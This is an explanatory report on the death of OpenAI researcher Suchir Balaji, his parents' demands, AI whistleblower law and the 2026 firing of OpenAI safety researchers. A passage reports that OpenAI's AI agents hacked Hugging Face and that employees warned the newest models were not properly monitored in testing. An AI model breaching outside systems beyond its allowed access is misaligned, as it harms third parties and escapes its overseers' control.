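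This is much better evidence than an argument between hired or official experts, because the reporters could compare the claims with recordings made before the dispute began. It still depends on how complete the building's records were, which the parents also contest.

WeMoral adds that the *Standard* reported that Balaji had a history of depression and was taking antidepressants when he died. Even a confirmed diagnosis of depression wouldn't show how he died, and the official file casts doubt on the claim about antidepressants. The city's laboratory tested for about twenty antidepressants and related compounds and reported none, and the investigator found no medications in the apartment. However, the laboratory warned that the condition of the blood could have made some compounds harder to detect.

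By May 2026 the parents had hired a former FBI agent as their private investigator and said that new findings, some about ballistics, had emerged that month, but they didn't publicly disclose them. Ramarao still wanted to prove homicide, but Wang reported that the couple's immediate goal was to have the ruling changed to undetermined. This is easier to argue for, since they would need to show only that the evidence for suicide is too weak, not that someone else was there. The partial autopsy and the doubtful GHB result support that argument a little. The locked door and the entry records remain the main obstacles.

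As of December 2026, no change to the ruling has been made public, nor has any reopening of the case. In the joint letter, the police said they would reopen the case only if there were grounds for a criminal charge and the time limit for prosecution had not expired. California has no time limit for prosecuting murder, so the family would need new evidence that somebody committed a crime.

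## Whistleblower safety, accountability and the audience's response

The show notes for episode 63 mention a push for "justice and truth" but don't list any demands, so the best guide to what Ramarao and Ramamurthy wanted is what they said elsewhere around that time. Some of their demands concern Balaji's death, and a convincing account of how he died would settle them. Others concern the AI industry and would make sense even if he took his own life.

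### What the parents ask for

The main demand from Balaji's parents about his death is an FBI investigation. Their lawyers first asked the police, the medical examiner and the city administrator for a criminal investigation in mid-December 2024, according to Garfinkle and Schwartz. Within two weeks Ramarao was publicly calling for the FBI to investigate. By late January the couple were also appealing to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and trying to reach the Trump administration. "We want a special team to be assigned," Ramarao told India Currents.

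Local police and state prosecutors normally handle murders in the United States. But killing someone to stop them from testifying in a federal case is a federal crime. The *New York Times* lawsuit is in federal court, so the FBI could have a role if there were evidence of that motive. The bureau told *Fortune* it could neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The parents also wanted records. *The Death of an AI Whistleblower* (Silverman, 2026), a feature in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, reports that they later dropped their suit against the police. The demand for records is probably their easiest to support, because people can think the family should see the evidence without believing that Balaji was murdered. Two of Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they had no opinion on how he died but wanted a more thorough investigation. One said the police had never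 called. The same reasoning applies to the family's own evidence, but Ramarao has been more guarded about that. She declined Silverman's request for an interview in 2026, writing that when people push the couple for evidence, "it doesn't seem safe to get engaged".

What they want from OpenAI is less specific. Soon after the death, Ramarao told reporters that she wasn't "pointing fingers" at the company. NRI Affairs' *Indian-origin whistleblower's death sparks controversy* (2025) reported that by mid-January she was complaining that it had offered the family too little support and transparency. "We need to know what [he] knew and why he was silenced," she said, which assumes that somebody silenced him. OpenAI said that month that it had offered to help the police, but Ramarao later objected that the police were working with the company.

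Her demands about the industry go back at least to a vigil in December 2024, where she asked what telling the truth was worth if it could lead to someone's death, and whether whistleblowers had any protection. In September 2025, five months after Sherman's episode, she was preparing for a Capitol Hill briefing at the invitation of the group Whistleblowers of America. In Mac Ghlionn's *My son was murdered after whistleblowing on OpenAI*, she said that justice would mean a homicide ruling, punishment for everyone involved, the *Times* winning its copyright suit, and Sam Altman losing his job. Only the first two concern how her son died. Ramamurthy has campaigned more generally for "ethical AI" and started a memorial conference in his son's name.

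Whistleblower laws also wouldn't do much about the danger the parents describe, because murder is already illegal and these laws mostly protect people's jobs. They might help indirectly, since someone who can safely report early, with a lawyer and a formal record, is less isolated, and there is less to gain by silencing a witness whose evidence is already on file.

### Whether the law would have covered Balaji

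People often call any insider who alleges wrongdoing a whistleblower, and most coverage of Balaji uses the word. Garfinkle and Schwartz noted that some object to it in his case because he revealed no inside information that wasn't already known. He offered an insider's judgment that a publicly known practice was illegal. Legally, whether the information is new matters less than what the person reported, who received the report, and how the employer responded.

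California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected violations of state or federal law, so a copyright complaint could qualify. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explaining that the law protects employees from being fired when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to the press or a private group. Balaji went to a newspaper, so the law would not have protected him. He had also resigned two months earlier, so OpenAI could no longer fire him.

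Balaji might have had a stronger claim if he had complained internally first, but his mother's accounts of whether he did are hard to reconcile. She told ThePrint that he hesitated to raise the copyright problem at work because he feared repercussions. Mac Ghlionn reports her saying that OpenAI deliberately marginalized him after he raised concerns about its methods, and that he did no research in his last few months there. Both accounts could be true if he hesitated before speaking up. If OpenAI sidelined him for reporting a suspected violation, that might have been unlawful retaliation. But no public document shows that he complained, and the friends who spoke to *Fortune* didn't remember him mentioning copyright.

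California has since passed a law specifically for AI, SB 53, which was signed in September 2025. It protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. A danger is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law would not protect a former researcher with a complaint about copyright.

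Senators including the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would define which harms AI workers can report and how the law protects them. It was still in committee when Silverman wrote about it in April 2026. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, told him that AI workers' current rights are "particularly unclear and confusing". For example, it's uncertain whether current law protects someone who reports a harm that hasn't happened yet or one that isn't illegal.

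A researcher who thinks next year's model could escape human control may have no legal violation to report, and for people worried about extinction, that is the most important gap in whistleblower protection. Balaji, by contrast, could name a law he thought OpenAI was breaking, but no one would call the breach a threat to public safety. Because copyright infringement violates federal law, a statute covering every federal violation in AI development would include his complaint, but one limited to public dangers would not. Neither would help much if it protected only reports to officials and employers.

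### The strain of speaking out

Daren Firestone, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that whistleblowers often feel lonely and doubtful. "It creates enormous pressure on somebody and a feeling of isolation," he said. He advises clients to stay anonymous and use official channels such as government tip lines, but Balaji did neither.

Firestone was describing whistleblowers in general, and there isn't much evidence that Balaji felt this way. Ramarao remembers him as proud and unafraid on a hike in early November. Two friends on his last backpacking trip noticed nothing wrong. The official file records Ramarao saying that he was under stress and looking for work, but in February 2025 she denied telling the medical examiner's office this. She said in *Protesters gather against OpenAI show support for Suchir Balaji*, an article in the student newspaper Golden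 Gate Xpress, that he had job offers worth $850,000 to $1.5 million. Such offers are also hard to reconcile with Mac Ghlionn's report that Balaji had told Ramarao speaking up meant career death, unless he received them before he went public.

Silverman compares Balaji with John Barnett, who had accused Boeing of ignoring safety procedures and died in March 2024 while he was giving testimony against the company. Silverman concludes that Barnett, who left a long note about his despair, probably killed himself, though many people suspected murder. The note also condemned the whistleblower protection system. Silverman thinks intimidation, legal threats and money troubles have destroyed more whistleblowers than hired killers have. He gives no figures, but it seems that campaigners can take these pressures seriously without deciding how Balaji died.

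Mary Inman, another whistleblower lawyer, co-founded Psst.org to try to reduce the isolation. It lets insiders deposit a complaint in a kind of digital lockbox. If several people from the same company do so, Psst.org can put them in touch so that nobody has to be the first to come forward. This could have suited Balaji, but only if colleagues shared his view of copyright.

### The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

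The best recent evidence about pressure on insiders at OpenAI comes from a case unrelated to Balaji's. Around the end of September 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked the software company Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does safety research. OpenAI had allowed both outside groups to examine its records.

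The three described their firings on X, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said the reason given was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

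OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, used disappearing messages. That could mean they were hiding leaks, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. The lawmakers asked exactly what the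 three had shared and with whom, which is the main thing outsiders would need to know to judge the firings.

Bullock said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. That view is reasonable, because details of OpenAI's computer systems could help a thief or an attacker, and a company can't let each employee decide which outsiders to trust with them. But groups like METR may be much better than a government office at recognizing a dangerous result. If the law protects only reports to officials, the people best able to understand a warning may not hear it.

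Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could discourage its other researchers from talking to outside evaluators. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will tend to avoid anything similar. The three warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Balesni also feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

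The Democrats' letter also cites a *Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. If the report is right, the employees used the channel that the law protects, and it didn't help. Their warning bears much more directly on the danger Sherman's podcast covers than anything Balaji published.

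Leaving a company before speaking out, as Balaji did, can also be expensive. When Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs the research group Palisade, spoke to Sherman in 2026, he cited Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. According to the episode's notes on Apple Podcasts, Kokotajlo gave up a large amount of equity to speak freely. His example and the firings support Ramarao's call for whistleblower protection better than her son's case does. But the people in these examples lost jobs or money, which doesn't make it more likely that somebody killed Balaji.

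### How people in AI safety reacted

We found no independent commentary on "Justice For Suchir" and don't have its view count or listener comments, so we can't tell whether its audience found the interview convincing.

On 22 February, seven weeks before the episode, Stop AI (2025) held a "Justice For Suchir" protest outside OpenAI. Stop AI is one of the groups that Sherman asks listeners to support in his notes. It demanded an FBI investigation, federal protection for AI whistleblowers, the closure of OpenAI by the government and a permanent government ban on AGI. In its invitation, the group based the first two demands on the circumstances of the death and the other two on experts' estimates of extinction risk. It also stated as fact that Balaji had been killed. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was more careful at the protest, where he told Golden Gate Xpress that there was "potential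 for that" and that a full investigation was needed.

The newspaper estimated that about 35 people came, and Ramarao was among those who spoke to its reporter. Some protesters locked the building's front doors and chanted "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified." Police arrested several of them. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* also mentions calls to investigate the death and a protester's argument that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system without proof that it will stay safe. At least one activist group had therefore linked Balaji's death to AI safety before Sherman interviewed the parents.

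An anonymous contributor to an effective altruism forum reacted quite differently in *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with AI companies. The writer says Balaji died by "either suicide or 'suicide'", leaving the question open. They blame the AI safety community for not supporting him and argue that his death would have been "unthinkable" with enough help around him. The guide recommends staying around trusted friends, leaving copies of important information with a lawyer, and finding a therapist. The writer also claims that the head of a leading AI company made veiled threats against them, but gives no name or evidence. Most of the advice would be sensible even if that claim were wrong. The writer co-founded a nonprofit, More Light, to connect insiders with lawyers, security experts and therapists.

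### Extinction or present harms

A later debate among campaigners helps explain why Ramarao and Ramamurthy might appeal to some of them and worry others. In March 2026, at a gathering of Pause AI volunteers in Brussels called PauseCon, Sherman and Max Winga debated whether to lead with extinction or with present harms. The debate was not a response to the Balaji interview, and the Play Podcasts notes don't mention Balaji or record which side each man took. According to the notes, the problem is that the public mostly agrees with the movement but doesn't show up, and Sherman said of the movement's efforts that "nothing is working" fast enough.

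Several of Sherman's guests that winter favored starting with present harms. Maxime Fournes, the head of Pause AI's global organization, discussed lost jobs and harm to young people as ways to introduce the subject of extinction. Philip Trippenbach, a communications strategist, discussed search data showing that people were less interested in extinction than in AI's effects on jobs and children. He and Sherman considered whether "this isn't fair" might be a stronger message than "we're all going to die".

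Balaji's story fits that message well. He thought a rich company had taken other people's work without paying, and his parents think the authorities dismissed his death too quickly. Listeners can care about both without having a view on AGI. His story also has a more practical appeal. Peter Sparber, who used to help the tobacco industry fight regulation, told Sherman that campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business, for example through liability. A successful copyright suit would at least show investors that AI companies can be made to pay, though it would penalize them for how they got their data rather than for building something dangerous.

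This gives advocates who would rather lead with the risk of extinction a reason for caution. A listener who joins over copyright may be satisfied when authors get paid. The murder claim carries a bigger risk, because extinction already sounds far-fetched to many people, and campaigners need those people to trust their judgment about evidence. If campaigners repeat an accusation that the public evidence doesn't support, skeptics will have an easy reason to dismiss their other claims. Silverman, who is sympathetic to Balaji, thinks Balaji's story is now more likely to survive as "a right-wing meme" than to bring about reform.

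Campaigners can avoid most of that risk by asking for open records and better whistleblower laws without saying that anyone killed Balaji. This would be harder with his parents as guests, since they believe he was murdered and reasonably want to say so. An interviewer would have to let them speak and tell listeners why the medical examiner disagreed.
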